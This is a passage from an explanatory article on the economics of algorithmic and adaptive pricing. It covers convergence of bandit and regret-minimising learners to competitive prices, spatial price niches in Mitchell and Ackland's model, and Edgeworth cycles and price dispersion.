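| 0.1 | all later rounds |

The last step, from 0.2 to 0.1, is by far the slowest. In each round at 0.2, a price of 0.1 would have earned 0.01 more. In each earlier, higher-priced round, 0.1 would have earned 0.07 less than 0.2 would, so it takes seven rounds at 0.2 to offset each one. More rounds at 0.5 would lengthen every later stage in proportion.

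The theorem covers any game with finitely many choices, even if profits are noisy. Its implications for prices depend on demand. When one unit sells whatever the price, elimination on the ten-price grid stops at 0.2, because 0.1 and 0.2 are both Nash prices. With linear demand for imperfect substitutes, at most two neighbouring prices survive, one on either side of what the Nash price would be if prices could take any value. With logit demand, the surviving prices lie between the lowest and highest Nash prices on the grid.

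The theorem covers only versions of Exp3 that cut their random experimentation very slowly, which Bichler and colleagues consider impractical. They therefore tested a version that experiments at a constant rate, which the theorem doesn't cover, and three other bandit algorithms. The tests used five two-seller markets, with ten runs of 250,000 rounds each. Prices ended well above Nash only when both sellers used UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried prices to each price's average profit and charges the price with the highest total.

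### How high prices can go without external regret

Exp3 has no external regret when suitably tuned, but the proof that it converges relies on its being mean-based. Having no external regret doesn't guarantee convergence, as the sellers alternating between 0.2 and 0.4 illustrate. Maiti and colleagues ask how profitable such arrangements can get.

Suppose two sellers face buyers who want one unit in total, costs are zero, and prices can take any value up to 1. In every round both sellers charge the same price x, drawn at random, and each earns U on average. A seller that always charged p would win the whole market whenever x was above p, and would earn p × Pr(x > p) on average. External regret is zero only if this is never more than U, so Pr(x > p) can be at most U/p. Adding up these probabilities over all prices from 0 to 1 shows that the average of x is at most U + U ln(1/U). Since the sellers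 split the revenue, the average of x is also 2U. So 2U can be at most U + U ln(1/U), which means that U is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

To reach that limit, the sellers charge 1 in 37% of rounds and spread their prices between 0.37 and 1 in the rest. The average price is 0.74. A seller that always charged 0.5 would win the market 74% of the time, and one that always charged 0.9 would win it 41% of the time. Either way, it would earn an average of 0.37, the same as it earns already.

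Maiti and colleagues found the same limit by computer. For grids of 10 to 100 prices and several standard demand curves, they calculated the most a seller can earn in any coarse correlated equilibrium where both sellers charge the same price. As the grid becomes finer, this maximum approaches about 1/e of monopoly profit for each seller, so together they can earn at most about 74% of what a perfect cartel would.

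They also prove that in every market where demand never rises with price, some coarse correlated equilibrium gives each seller at least 1/(4e²) of monopoly profit, or about 3.4%. This is much lower than the 1/e figure, which is the best case in the particular markets they computed. Neither figure is a prediction of what a given pair of algorithms will earn.

Maiti and colleagues state that their high-price results concern what is possible. For any coarse correlated equilibrium between two sellers, there are learners without external regret whose play converges to it, but these learners may be unusual. For instance, two programs could follow a shared schedule of prices and switch to exponential weights if the schedule became costly. Neither would have external regret, but few firms would arrive at such a pair without coordinating. Mean-based learners can't sustain the lottery between 0.37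 and 1, because they eliminate prices one by one from the top.

Adding sellers leaves much less room for high prices. With n sellers, each gets only 1/n of the revenue at the shared price, but a seller that undercuts still wins the whole market. The calculation above then gives a limit of e^(1−n) for each seller:

| Sellers | Each seller's best share of monopoly profit | All sellers together |
|---|---|---|
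| 2 | 37% | 74% |
| 3 | 14% | 41% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 2% | 9% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 4% |

Maiti and colleagues' computations show the same exponential decline, with profits negligible beyond five sellers. Their proven bound on total profit also falls exponentially but is looser. With zero costs, one unit of demand and 100 prices, the bound for n sellers is 0.04 + n·e^(1−n/2), which is below the monopoly profit of 1 only when there are at least six sellers.

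### Why swaps bring prices down

The lottery between 0.37 and 1 survives comparison with any fixed price because a fixed price applies in every round. Always charging 0.99 wins the market when the shared price is 1 but sells nothing in most other rounds. A swap changes the price only in rounds where the seller would have charged a particular amount. When a seller is about to charge 1, it knows that its rival is charging 1 too, so switching to 0.99 in just those rounds raises its profit in them from 0.50 to 0.99.

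The same reasoning works against any arrangement with high prices, much as it did for randomised Nash equilibria. Swapping the highest price in use for some other price is always profitable, until the highest price is so close to cost that the margin lost by cutting it one step outweighs the extra sales.

Maiti and colleagues prove that in any correlated equilibrium between two sellers with equal costs, each seller earns at most one grid step times the demand at the lowest price above cost. On the ten-price grid with one unit of demand, this limit is 0.10, which is what each seller earns when both charge 0.2. If prices move in cents, the limit is one cent for each unit the market would buy at the lowest price above cost. Two learners without swap regret therefore end up within about a grid step of cost, whatever the shape of demand.

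One such learner may not be enough. Maiti and colleagues construct a case with fixed demand in which one seller has no swap regret, the other has no external regret, and both keep earning a constant fraction of monopoly profit however fine the price grid. The first seller spreads out its prices so that its rival would earn about the same from any fixed price over a wide range. Because the rival considers only fixed prices, it finds no better option. But with three or more sellers, two learners without swap regret are enough to hold every seller's profit to the one-step limit, even if the others consider only fixed prices.

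When sellers have unequal costs, ruling out swap regret narrows the range of possible prices less. The usual prediction is that the cheaper seller charges just under its rival's cost and takes the market. Maiti and colleagues simulated pairs of learners without swap regret for 10 million rounds, with one seller's cost set at zero. When the other's cost was 0.5, the cheaper seller most often charged about 0.5, as predicted. When the other's cost was 1, equal to the highest allowed price, the cheaper seller most often charged about 0.8, and that price varied with the two sellers' learning rates. A rival that never makes a sale loses nothing by setting a price below its own cost, so many prices are consistent with equilibrium, and which one emerges depends on the details of how the sellers learn.

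### A round robin of seven learners

The theorems don't establish how standard algorithms behave against each other. In October 2026, Bichler and colleagues reported tests of seven such algorithms in the paper that also studies language model sellers. They paired every algorithm with every other and with a copy of itself, which made 28 markets. In each market, two sellers with a marginal cost of 0.10 chose from 21 prices between 0.10 and 0.36, and the seller with the lower price sold 1,000 units. Because of ties, the three lowest prices (0.100, 0.113 and 0.126) are all Nash prices. Each market ran for 10 million rounds with ten random seeds, and the algorithms experimented less over time.

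Three of the seven algorithms learned only from their own profits: Exp3, UCB and a bandit version of Blum and Mansour's method. Three others had full information. Follow-the-regularised-leader and regret matching shift gradually towards prices with better records, while weighted fictitious play picks the best reply to the rival's past prices, giving recent rounds the most weight. The seventh was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts its behavior to increase total profit over a series of rounds.

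In 25 of the 28 markets, the final price was at or below the highest Nash price. That includes 20 of the 21 markets without UCB. The table shows the three exceptions, with the price on a scale from 0 at marginal cost to 1 at the ceiling. The last column is the sum of what each seller could have gained by changing its behavior alone, as a share of monopoly profit.

| Market | Final price | Price on the 0–1 scale | Gain from changing alone |
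|---|---|---|---|
| UCB against UCB | 0.343 | 0.93 | 83% |
| PPO against weighted fictitious play | 0.219 | 0.46 | 33% |
| UCB against PPO | 0.166 | 0.25 | 18% |

In the other 25 markets, the possible gain was below 3%. Two copies of UCB keep the price high because they tend to try the same prices at the same time, and so rarely record what undercutting would earn. No threat or agreement is involved.

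All 22 pairings with at least one of the four regret minimisers (Exp3, Blum and Mansour's method, follow-the-regularised-leader and regret matching) ended at Nash prices. In the three exceptions, both sellers used other algorithms. UCB, for example, is not counted as a regret minimiser because it has low regret when each price's profit varies randomly around a fixed average, but not necessarily against a rival that keeps adapting. Maiti and colleagues' theorems allow some of the 22 pairings, such as Exp3 against itself, to sustain high prices, but none did. This is fairly strong evidence that the high-price equilibria are hard to reach by ordinary learning, though it comes from one market with two sellers and a single configuration of each algorithm.

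PPO reached Nash prices in five of its seven markets, even though it maximises total profit over time. This also counts against the common explanation that high prices arise whenever an algorithm takes future profit into account.

### What slow convergence is worth

The round robin ran for 10 million rounds because some learners needed millions to settle. Bichler and colleagues counted a market as settled once its average price in each block of 10,000 rounds stayed at or very near the Nash prices. The time this took depended mostly on what the sellers could see. The last column of the table converts rounds into time at one price change every ten minutes, the average that Bichler and colleagues cite for products on Amazon in 2018.

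| Sellers with full information | Rounds until prices settled | Time at one change every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Within the first 10,000 | Up to 10 weeks |
| One | Median 50,000 | About 1 year |
| Neither | Median 600,000 | About 11 years |

The slowest markets took several million rounds, or decades at that pace. Few products keep the same costs, buyers and competitors for even 11 years. So if both sellers learn only from their own profits, the Nash price may be a better guide to the direction prices are moving in than to what buyers pay. Faster rivals can also exploit the delay. In the same paper, language model sellers earned most of the profit by undercutting learners whose prices were still settling.

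Practical algorithms can be quicker than these figures suggest, because the round robin used settings suited to finding where prices end up, with experimentation fading slowly. In the earlier tests with a constant rate of experimentation, Exp3 came close to the Nash price after roughly 50,000 rounds in a market with linear demand. Thompson sampling needed fewer rounds. It draws a plausible profit for each price from its current estimates and charges the price with the highest draw.

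Standard bandit algorithms also waste information, because they treat prices as unrelated options. In a winner-takes-all market, a seller that wins every buyer at 0.3 would also have won them at 0.2, and one that sells nothing at 0.3 would have sold nothing at 0.4. A learner that made these inferences could rule out many prices after a single round.

A change in the market can undo much of the progress toward Nash prices. Bichler and colleagues let one seller operate alone for 50,000 rounds, then added a second and ran the market for another 200,000. They ran this simulation once with Exp3 and once with Thompson sampling. The first seller had learned to charge a high price, and it began lowering it as soon as the rival arrived. But as a monopolist it had almost stopped trying low prices, which had earned little then. Under both algorithms, prices were still above the Nash level when the simulation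 ended.

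## The case that several prices persist side by side

Sellers that copy the top earner, or that learn from their own profits, mostly end up at or near one price. Several prices can last side by side only if the more expensive sellers have some buyers to themselves.

In *Strategy bifurcation and spatial inhomogeneity in a simple model of competing sellers*, Mitchell and Ackland (2007) simulated a market where cheap sellers and several separate groups of expensive ones stayed in business together, although every seller sold the same good and had the same costs.

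### A line of sellers with a buyer between each pair

The market is a long line of sites, each with room for one seller. One buyer lives between each pair of neighbouring sites and can reach only those two. Sellers start with prices drawn at random from a range that begins at 1.

1. Every seller pays an overhead of 2, the cost of stocking one unit for each of its two possible buyers.
2. Each buyer buys one unit from the cheaper of the two sellers next to it. If only one site has a seller, the buyer pays whatever that seller asks. If neither has one, the buyer goes without.
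3. Sellers add their takings to their capital, and unsold stock perishes.
4. A seller whose capital is below zero goes bankrupt and leaves its site empty.
5. At each empty site, a new seller opens with probability γ, the replacement probability. It has no capital. It picks an existing seller at random and charges that seller's price plus or minus a small random amount of at most Δ, but never less than 1.

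A unit costs 1 to supply, so the standard Bertrand prediction is a price of 1. Δ mainly affects how long the market takes to settle, so γ is the parameter that matters.

No seller changes its price. Mitchell and Ackland point out that sellers fail so often that two neighbours seldom compete for more than one round, and so could learn little about each other. The sites do adapt in a sense, because when a seller fails, a new one takes over its site and copies a surviving seller's price. The new seller could be an independent shop copying a known business plan or a new branch of a franchise. It is as likely to copy a seller that barely survived as one that has grown rich.

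### What to expect without geography

Suppose all prices are just above 1. A seller then needs both of its buyers to cover the overhead. Let α be the share of sites with a seller at the start of a round, and suppose these sellers are scattered at random. A seller has no neighbours with probability (1 − α)², and it survives. It has one neighbour with probability 2α(1 − α), and it survives if it is the cheaper of the two, which happens half the time. It has two neighbours with probability α², and it survives if it is the cheapest of the three, which happens a third of the time. Its chance of survival is therefore

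(1 − α)² + α(1 − α) + α²/3 = 1 − α + α²/3.

With γ at ½, new sellers open at half of the sites that are empty after the bankruptcies. The share of occupied sites stays the same from round to round when

α = ½ [1 + α(1 − α + α²/3)],

which gives α ≈ 0.66. Mitchell and Ackland's simulations, started with all prices near cost, settled at 0.71 instead.

The difference arises because very cheap sellers come to occupy every other site instead of staying scattered at random. The sites between them keep filling and emptying. A seller charging almost exactly 1 undercuts nearly everyone and keeps both of its buyers. If two such sellers are two sites apart, a newcomer that opens between them sells nothing and fails in its first round. To last there, it would have to charge less than both neighbours and any sellers that later replaced them.

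| Arrangement at γ = ½ | Sites occupied at the start of a round | Sites whose seller survives the round |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers scattered at random | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Simulation | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Perfect alternation | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At a price of 1, this market can support sellers on at most half of its sites, because buyers spend 1 per site and each seller needs 2. The simulations fell short of half because the alternating pattern starts in many places at once. Some stretches have cheap sellers on odd-numbered sites and others have them on even-numbered sites. Where two such stretches meet, adding or removing a single cheap seller does not make the patterns line up.

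Mitchell and Ackland also worked out what fully rational sellers would do without the map. Two sellers compete for one buyer, and each pays 1 for its stock whether or not it sells. A seller charging p gains p − 1 if its rival charges more, and loses 1 if its rival charges less. In the mixed equilibrium every price in use earns the same, and since a price of 1 earns zero, they all do:

(p − 1) × Pr(rival charges more) = Pr(rival charges less).

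The two probabilities add up to 1, so the rival charges more than p with probability 1/p, giving a density of 1/p². Half of all prices would be above 2 and a tenth above 10. The ten-price grid allowed no such equilibrium, but here sellers can charge any price. Sellers also never stay closed in equilibrium, because if one sometimes did, the other would gain by opening more often.

This curve falls smoothly as the price rises. But when Mitchell and Ackland started the simulation with a wide range of prices, most sellers priced just above 1, and the rest formed separate groups at higher prices with few sellers in between.

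### How an expensive seller stays in business

An expensive seller directly between two very cheap ones would sell nothing. The expensive sellers that lasted had each replaced a very cheap seller in the alternating pattern, so the nearest very cheap sellers were two sites away. The table shows one round in such a stretch, assuming the cheap sellers at either end also win their outer buyers.

| Site | Price | Buyers served | Change in capital |
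|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 (newcomer) | 1.02 | 1 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (empty) | – | – | – |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |

The newcomer at site 2 takes a buyer from the expensive seller at site 3 but loses its other potential buyer to the seller at site 1. One sale at 1.02 does not cover an overhead of 2, so the newcomer fails at once. The same would happen to a cheap newcomer at site 4. The very cheap sellers protect the expensive one by taking the customers its immediate neighbours would need to survive.

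The sites on either side of the expensive seller start each round occupied with probability γ. It is convenient to count capital in overheads. A seller charging 2 gains one overhead if both neighbours are missing, breaks even if one is missing, and loses one overhead if both are there and undercut it. Its expected gain per round is

(1 − γ)² − γ² = 1 − 2γ.

This is positive when γ is below ½ and negative when γ is above it. Capital follows a random walk that stops when it falls below zero, so one can also calculate how long a seller starting with nothing will last:

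| γ | Expected gain per round, in overheads | How long the seller lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 82% never go bankrupt |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 56% never go bankrupt |
| 0.5 | 0 | All eventually fail, but the average lifetime is infinite |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 5 rounds on average |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 2.5 rounds on average |

Mitchell and Ackland first tried this calculation with randomly scattered neighbours, present about 68% of the time. An expensive seller would then last about three rounds at γ = ½. In the simulations, though, the average lifetime of expensive sellers kept growing with the length of the run, which led them to look at where these sellers were. An expensive price can persist even if all its sellers eventually fail, as long as one newcomer, on average, copies each seller before it fails.

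In the simulations, the number of sellers also fluctuated very widely near γ = ½. As γ approached 1, new sellers filled almost every empty site immediately, and all sellers charged the Bertrand price.

The random walk only partly explains this threshold. A seller in the same position charging p expects 2(1 − γ) buyers, so it breaks even at a price of 1/(1 − γ). That price is 2.5 at γ = 0.6 and 4 at γ = 0.75, so sellers charging more than 2 should be able to survive above the threshold. Competition among expensive sellers may prevent this. A newcomer charging 2 or more can survive on a single buyer, so it can open next to another expensive seller and undercut it without failing after one round, as a cheap newcomer would. Mitchell and Ackland observe that expensive sellers will eventually open next to each other, and that the cheaper of the two then gains at the other's expense. This pushes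 their prices down towards 2, where the threshold is ½.

### Why prices gather in bands

The expensive sellers gathered at first just above whole-number prices because sellers pay overhead as a lump sum each round. A seller charging 4 that serves one buyer in its first round has 2 left after paying its overhead, which is just enough to survive a second round with no sales. A seller charging 3.90 has 1.90 left and fails in the second round. Odd prices offer a smaller advantage because a seller charging 3 needs two sales to last one round longer than a seller charging 2 with the same number of sales.

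A price between 1 and 2 has the drawbacks of both. At 1.50, a new seller needs two buyers to survive its first round, as it would at 1, but it loses them to any cheaper seller. When Δ is 0.04, a line of copiers that started near 1 would need at least 25 upward steps to reach 2, and would have to survive at these intermediate prices along the way. Mitchell and Ackland compare the bands to biological species because sellers in one band cannot turn into sellers in another through small changes.

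Once a band has formed, its members become each other's main competitors. Sellers priced slightly below the whole number can survive by undercutting the rest of the band. In the simulation with 100,000 sellers, the band at 2 began as a sharp peak just above 2, then moved down and spread out until lower earnings per sale offset the advantage of undercutting. The main features were the same with a million sellers.

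Bands tied to whole numbers could easily be an artefact of everyone trading at the same moment. To check, Mitchell and Ackland picked buyers at random to shop and sellers at random to pay overheads, so that each did so once per round on average. They also let sellers hold unlimited stock, since a seller might now meet the same buyer twice. Prices near whole numbers were still the most common. In another test, they allowed prices below 1 and gave each seller d potential buyers and an overhead of d, where d was four or seven. Some prices were again favoured, namely those equal to dn/m, at which m sales exactly pay the overhead for n rounds.

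These tests make it unlikely that the bands depend on synchronised trading or on having two buyers per seller. But sellers still paid their overhead in a lump and went bankrupt as soon as they ended a round without capital. A shop with a line of credit would have less reason to prefer 4 to 3.90. Cheap and expensive sellers still coexist as long as there are protected positions, wherever exactly the bands lie.

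### Two lasting states in the same market

Below γ = ½, the starting prices determine the outcome. If all sellers start close to 1, prices stay there indefinitely, even though expensive sellers could survive if there were any. If starting prices cover a wide range, several price bands persist. Mitchell and Ackland call this regime metastable.

The market would leave the low-price state only if enough sellers charged high prices for that group to establish itself. Small copying errors, the only disturbance in the model, cannot produce such a group because sellers at intermediate prices do badly. This argument would not apply to a newcomer that could try any price.

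In a small market, chance may also eliminate every seller in a price band. No one is then left at that price to copy, so the band cannot easily reappear, and the market should drift towards fewer prices over time. The simulations that produced the clearest bands had 100,000 sellers or more, and the same variety may not last among a few dozen shops.

### More sellers and fewer unserved buyers

In the simulations, markets with several price bands had more sellers in business and fewer buyers who went without the good than markets where prices were held near cost, so expensive sellers were not simply taking business from cheap ones. In the markets with several price bands, the share of unserved buyers was roughly constant below γ = ½ and changed with the square of γ above it. In the markets where prices started near cost, the share followed a quadratic curve in γ throughout.

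A higher average price supports more sellers. *Boom and bust in continuous time evolving economic model* (Mitchell and Ackland, 2008), a follow-up in which sellers and buyers act at random times, gives an approximate rule that an average price of P supports sellers on P/2 of the sites. Sellers occupy about half the sites at an average price of 1 and about three quarters at 1.50. When more sites are occupied, fewer buyers have an empty site on both sides.

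It is less clear whether buyers benefit, because some pay 2 or 4 for a good that costs 1, and the model does not define how much they value it. In the model, a buyer with only one seller in reach will pay any price. If no buyer would pay as much as 2, no seller could survive on one buyer a round, and all the bands from 2 upwards would disappear.

### Survival without equilibrium

Sellers can charge different prices in a Nash equilibrium, so price differences alone are not evidence against one. Prices in the 1/p² mixture, which is an equilibrium, vary enormously, but they all earn the same, and no seller could earn more by charging a different price.

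Neither condition holds in the spatial market. In the 2008 paper, Mitchell and Ackland distinguish cheap sellers, which on average hold almost no capital, from expensive ones, which accumulate it. Even the expensive sellers could earn more by raising their prices. At γ = ½, a seller in a protected position serves one buyer per round on average, so it would break even at a price of 2, gain 1 per round at 3, and gain 8 at 10. The very cheap sellers also have neighbours that keep failing. A seller charging 1 serves two buyers and breaks even, but if it alone switched to 3, it would serve one buyer on average and gain 1.

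Mitchell and Ackland concede that their market does not reach "a perfect Nash equilibrium". They attribute this to prices changing in jumps, only after a bankruptcy, and at different times at neighbouring sites. They suggest that sites might behave like rational sellers after an infinite time, but their simulations did not run long enough to tell.

The niches exist partly because no seller optimises. A seller that tracked the average profit from each price would soon stop charging 1. If all the cheap sellers did this, cheap newcomers would no longer fail so reliably beside the expensive sellers, and the protected positions would disappear. The model supports only the narrower claim that a market can keep several prices for a very long time when they spread through survival and random copying. This may describe small shops and franchises better than pricing software, but Mitchell and Ackland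 tested their price bands only in simulation.

### Why copying the best earner gives a different result

Newcomers in Mitchell and Ackland's spatial market copy other sellers, as do sellers in the models where copying leads to a single price, but they differ in whom they copy. Sellers that imitate the best need to see their rivals' profits. Ania notes that other kinds of copying, such as adopting the most popular choice, do not require this. The newcomers do not need to see profits either, because they copy survivors picked at random. A price's chance of being copied therefore depends on how many sellers use it.

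If all sellers on the line could see each other, the imitate-the-best rule would quickly destroy the niches. Suppose a seller charging 8 happened to serve two buyers, earning 14 after its overhead. If no one earned more, everyone would switch to 8. They would then share the buyers and earn 6 each on average, until someone tried 7, won two buyers and earned 12. Everyone would copy that price too. Prices would move a long way, but all the sellers would move together. On the circle that Khan and Peeters studied, sellers that see the whole market also end up charging the same price.

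Small price differences can persist when sellers copy only their neighbours. *An evolutionary model of price competition among spatially distributed firms* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2011) simulates 400 firms on a circle, with travel costs and a Nash price of 1. In each round, one firm adopts the price with the highest average profit among itself and its nearest neighbours. Without noise or experimentation, the average price ended at 1.28 when firms saw one neighbour on each side, and at 0.90 when they saw two on each side.

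Waltman and colleagues explain the higher figure with an example in which each firm sees one neighbour on each side and charges either 1.0 or 1.1. A block of firms charging 1.0 shrinks from its ends until two are left. Each of these two draws extra customers from its one expensive neighbour and earns 1.05. That neighbour earns 1.045, so neither cheap firm switches. The expensive neighbour does not switch either, because it also sees its other neighbour earning more at 1.1. The market therefore settles into mostly expensive firms with small groups of cheap ones, and every site stays occupied. But this argument assumes that firms never experiment, and the two prices are only 10% apart.

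| Model | Whose price a seller copies | Which sellers a buyer can use | Empty sites | Where prices settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ania | Top earner in the market | All | None | One price, equal to unit cost if that cost is constant |
| Khan and Peeters, full view | Top earner in the market | All, at a travel cost | None | One shared price at a time |
| Waltman and colleagues | Best-earning price nearby | All, at a travel cost | None | Around an average that depends on how far firms see, sometimes with islands |
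| Mitchell and Ackland | Any existing seller, when a new one opens | The nearest two | Yes, refilled with probability γ | Several bands if γ is low and starting prices are varied |

The evidence is strongest for the role of empty sites, because Mitchell and Ackland varied γ and the expensive sellers vanished when it was high. Limited reach must also matter; if every buyer could use every seller, only the cheapest would sell anything, however many sites were empty. It is unclear how much the niches depend on random copying. In the 2008 paper, Mitchell and Ackland had newcomers copy mostly within their own region, or copy a seller's past price instead of its current one, but they always picked the seller to be copied at random. Newcomers that favoured richer sellers would copy high prices more often, which might spread the expensive bands or undermine the cheap sellers that protect them.

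### Niches made of products

Sellers can also avoid competing with each other by selling different things. Kephart, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamics of an Information-Filtering Economy*, modelled brokers that buy news articles from a source and resell them to subscribers. Each broker chooses a price and the categories of news it offers. Subscribers are interested in only some categories, and going through irrelevant articles costs them something. Brokers also pay to deliver each article, so they may refuse subscribers who rarely buy.

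A niche in this model is a news category. If each of five brokers is the only one to cover its category, all five can charge the same price without competing. Mitchell and Ackland's sellers, by contrast, offer an identical good and survive at clearly different prices.

The brokers also use a different strategy, called "myoptimal" (myopically optimal), in which each in turn picks what would earn it the most if nobody else changed anything. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) reports a simulation with five such brokers, five equally popular categories and 1,000 consumers. The brokers compared only a limited number of small changes and occasional random ones. At costs where a broker with no competitors would have offered just one category, each broker settled in its own category after a period of heavy undercutting, and both profits and consumers' benefits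 were as high as they could be. When costs were low enough that a lone broker would have offered all five categories, the competition never stopped.

Brokers' specialization in separate categories is fragile. Kephart, Hanson and colleagues found in the 1998 paper that if consumers like one category even slightly more than the others, every broker cuts its price to win that category, and the less popular categories often go unserved.

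In the same paper, two brokers competing in a single category come closer to forming price niches. They undercut each other until the price falls to 0.389, where an article a consumer wants is worth 1. At that price, subscribers who seldom buy are not worth the cost of delivery, so the cheaper broker turns them away. The other broker does better by charging a high price and serving the people its rival rejected. A cheap seller and an expensive one briefly exist side by side, as on Mitchell and Ackland's line, but the cheaper broker then raises its price to just below the other's and the undercutting starts again. A cheap seller on the line instead keeps its price until it fails.

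Less thorough optimisation makes niches last longer. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald found that brokers in a market with unequally popular categories could each keep their own category for long periods when they considered only a few options, mostly close to what they were already doing. This state was metastable. Eventually a broker in a less profitable category discovered that it could gain for a while by undercutting another, and a round of price cuts followed before the brokers separated again.

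## The case that prices keep cycling

The two brokers competing for a single news category kept undercutting each other and then jumping back to a high price. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described such a pattern in 1925 while criticising Bertrand's model.

In the basic Bertrand game, a seller that raises its price above its rival's sells nothing, so prices can cycle only if something else makes the increase worthwhile.

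### Sellers that cannot serve everyone

Edgeworth attributed the cycles to limited capacity. Suppose each of two sellers on the ten-price grid can serve at most 70% of the buyers. The cheaper seller then sells 0.7 units, and the other sells the remaining 0.3 at any price up to 1.0. The sellers take turns, and each picks the price that earns the most against the rival's current price.

| Rival's price | Profit from undercutting by one step | Profit from matching | Profit from charging 1.0 | Best choice |
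|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

Prices fall from 1.0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, then return to 1.0. No pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium, because at least one seller can always earn more by changing its price.

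The cycle depends on capacity being neither too large nor too small. If each seller could serve the whole market, an expensive seller would have no leftover buyers, and prices would fall to the Nash level. If each could serve only half, undercutting would bring no extra sales, and both would charge 1.0. *Myopic oligopoly pricing* (Bos, Marini and Saulle, 2024) examines intermediate capacities with sellers that switch to any price that raises their current profit, even if another would raise it more. Prices can then move over a wider range than the sellers would use in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The paper also cites a laboratory study by Fonseca and Normann (2013), in which prices under capacity limits fitted Edgeworth cycles better than they fitted the mixed equilibrium.

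### A cycle that is itself an equilibrium

When sellers look ahead, prices can cycle even if each seller could serve the whole market. *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) models two sellers that take turns setting prices, so each price stays in force for two periods. Each seller maximises its total future profit and bases its choice only on the rival's current price. In the paper's example, costs are zero, demand is one minus the price, and the allowed prices are 0, 1/6, 2/6, ..., 1. One equilibrium produces the path below, which starts after both prices have fallen to zero.

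| Turn | Move | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A raises its price to 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B raises its price to 4/6 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | A cuts to 3/6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | B cuts to 2/6 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 5 | A cuts to 1/6 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 6 | B cuts to 0 | 0 | 0 |

A again faces a rival that charges zero. If the sellers are very patient, A raises its price with a probability of about 0.7 and otherwise stays at zero, leaving the decision to B.

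The sellers hesitate because the one that raises its price first earns less. Over these six turns, A earns 0.39 and B earns 0.44, so each would rather let the other go first. B cuts its price to zero on turn 6 for the same reason. B would earn 0.07 immediately by matching A at 1/6, but A would then cut to zero and leave B to decide whether to raise its price.

Neither seller can stop the slide by holding its price, since it expects the other to undercut it anyway. Maskin and Tirole observe that this mistrust is self-fulfilling. Even so, the two sellers together average about 52% of monopoly profit, including the turns spent waiting at zero. Maskin and Tirole prove that patient sellers never average less than half of monopoly profit in a symmetric equilibrium of this kind.

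The same example has another equilibrium in which both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1/2 forever, because each fears that a cut would start a price war. Maskin and Tirole show that every equilibrium of their model either reaches a single lasting price or never settles, and that both kinds exist when sellers are patient and price steps are small. They consider the steady monopoly price more plausible if sellers can renegotiate, since both would want to abandon a costly price war. So cycles are only one possible outcome in their theory. Noel (2004), in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*, searched for equilibria by computer and also found cycles with three sellers, with differentiated goods and with capacity limits.

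### Buyers who see only some of the prices

A seller can also count on some sales at a high price if not every buyer compares prices. Varian (1980) and Burdett and Judd (1983) modelled such markets. *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2020) uses a version of Burdett and Judd's model with 100 buyers per seller and no production costs. Two thirds of the buyers see one price, and one third see two prices and take the lower. Sellers charge at most 1.80, because above that price a buyer would rather pay to search again.

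The most expensive seller in this market sells 67 units, one in the middle sells 100, and the cheapest sells 133. If everyone charges 1.50, each earns 150, but a seller that charges a cent less earns about 199. If everyone charges 0.80, each earns 80, and a seller that gives up on the buyers who compare prices can earn 120 by charging 1.80. No shared price is therefore an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium of the model, prices are spread between 0.90 and 1.80 so that they all earn the same:

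0.90 × 133 = 1.20 × 100 = 1.80 × 67 = 120.

Half of the prices are below 1.20. But every price in the range earns 120, so no seller has a reason to maintain this exact distribution. Hopkins and Seymour (2002) asked in *The Stability of Price Dispersion under Seller and Consumer Learning* whether sellers that adapt to current conditions would arrive at this distribution.

Whether prices keep cycling depends on how sales fall as a seller moves from cheapest to most expensive. In the market above, sales drop by 25% from the cheapest seller to the middle one, and by 33% from the middle to the most expensive. When each percentage drop is larger than the last, as it is here, the equilibrium is unstable under a broad class of learning rules, including forms of imitation and reinforcement learning. The most expensive seller does poorly and a middling price does fairly well, so sellers bunch together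 at similar prices and then undercut each other.

Now suppose 80% of buyers see one price, 10% see two and 10% see three. The cheapest seller sells 130 units, the middle one 97.5 and the most expensive 80. Sales fall by 25% from the cheapest seller to the middle one, but by only 18% from the middle one to the most expensive, and the equilibrium is stable under the same class of rules. The larger gain comes from becoming the cheapest seller, and sellers spread out as they pursue it.

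Cason and colleagues simulated both markets with sellers that moved gradually towards the best current price, with some random error. Prices cycled in the unstable market and converged in the stable one. In *The dynamic instability of dispersed price equilibria*, Lahkar (2011) finds that under rules of this type, every equilibrium with dispersed prices is unstable in a version of Burdett and Judd's model with finitely many prices. In simulations, prices settle into a repeating cycle, which persists as the allowed prices get closer together, so a coarse price grid alone doesn't explain it.

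Some learning rules neither cycle nor reach Nash equilibrium. In *On the dynamic stability of a price dispersion model using gradient dynamics* (Rabanal and Lee, 2017), sellers moved their prices in whichever direction raised profit locally. The distribution of prices stopped changing, but not at the Nash equilibrium. A seller that moves only in small steps cannot jump from 0.90 to 1.80, the move that restarts a cycle.

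Hopkins and Seymour find that when buyers adapt as well, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which every seller charges the monopoly price.

### Telling a cycle from a set of niches

Price niches stay roughly where they are, while in a cycling market the whole price distribution rises and falls, and a seller that is cheap now may be expensive a minute later. The two can look alike in a single snapshot of a market like Burdett and Judd's.

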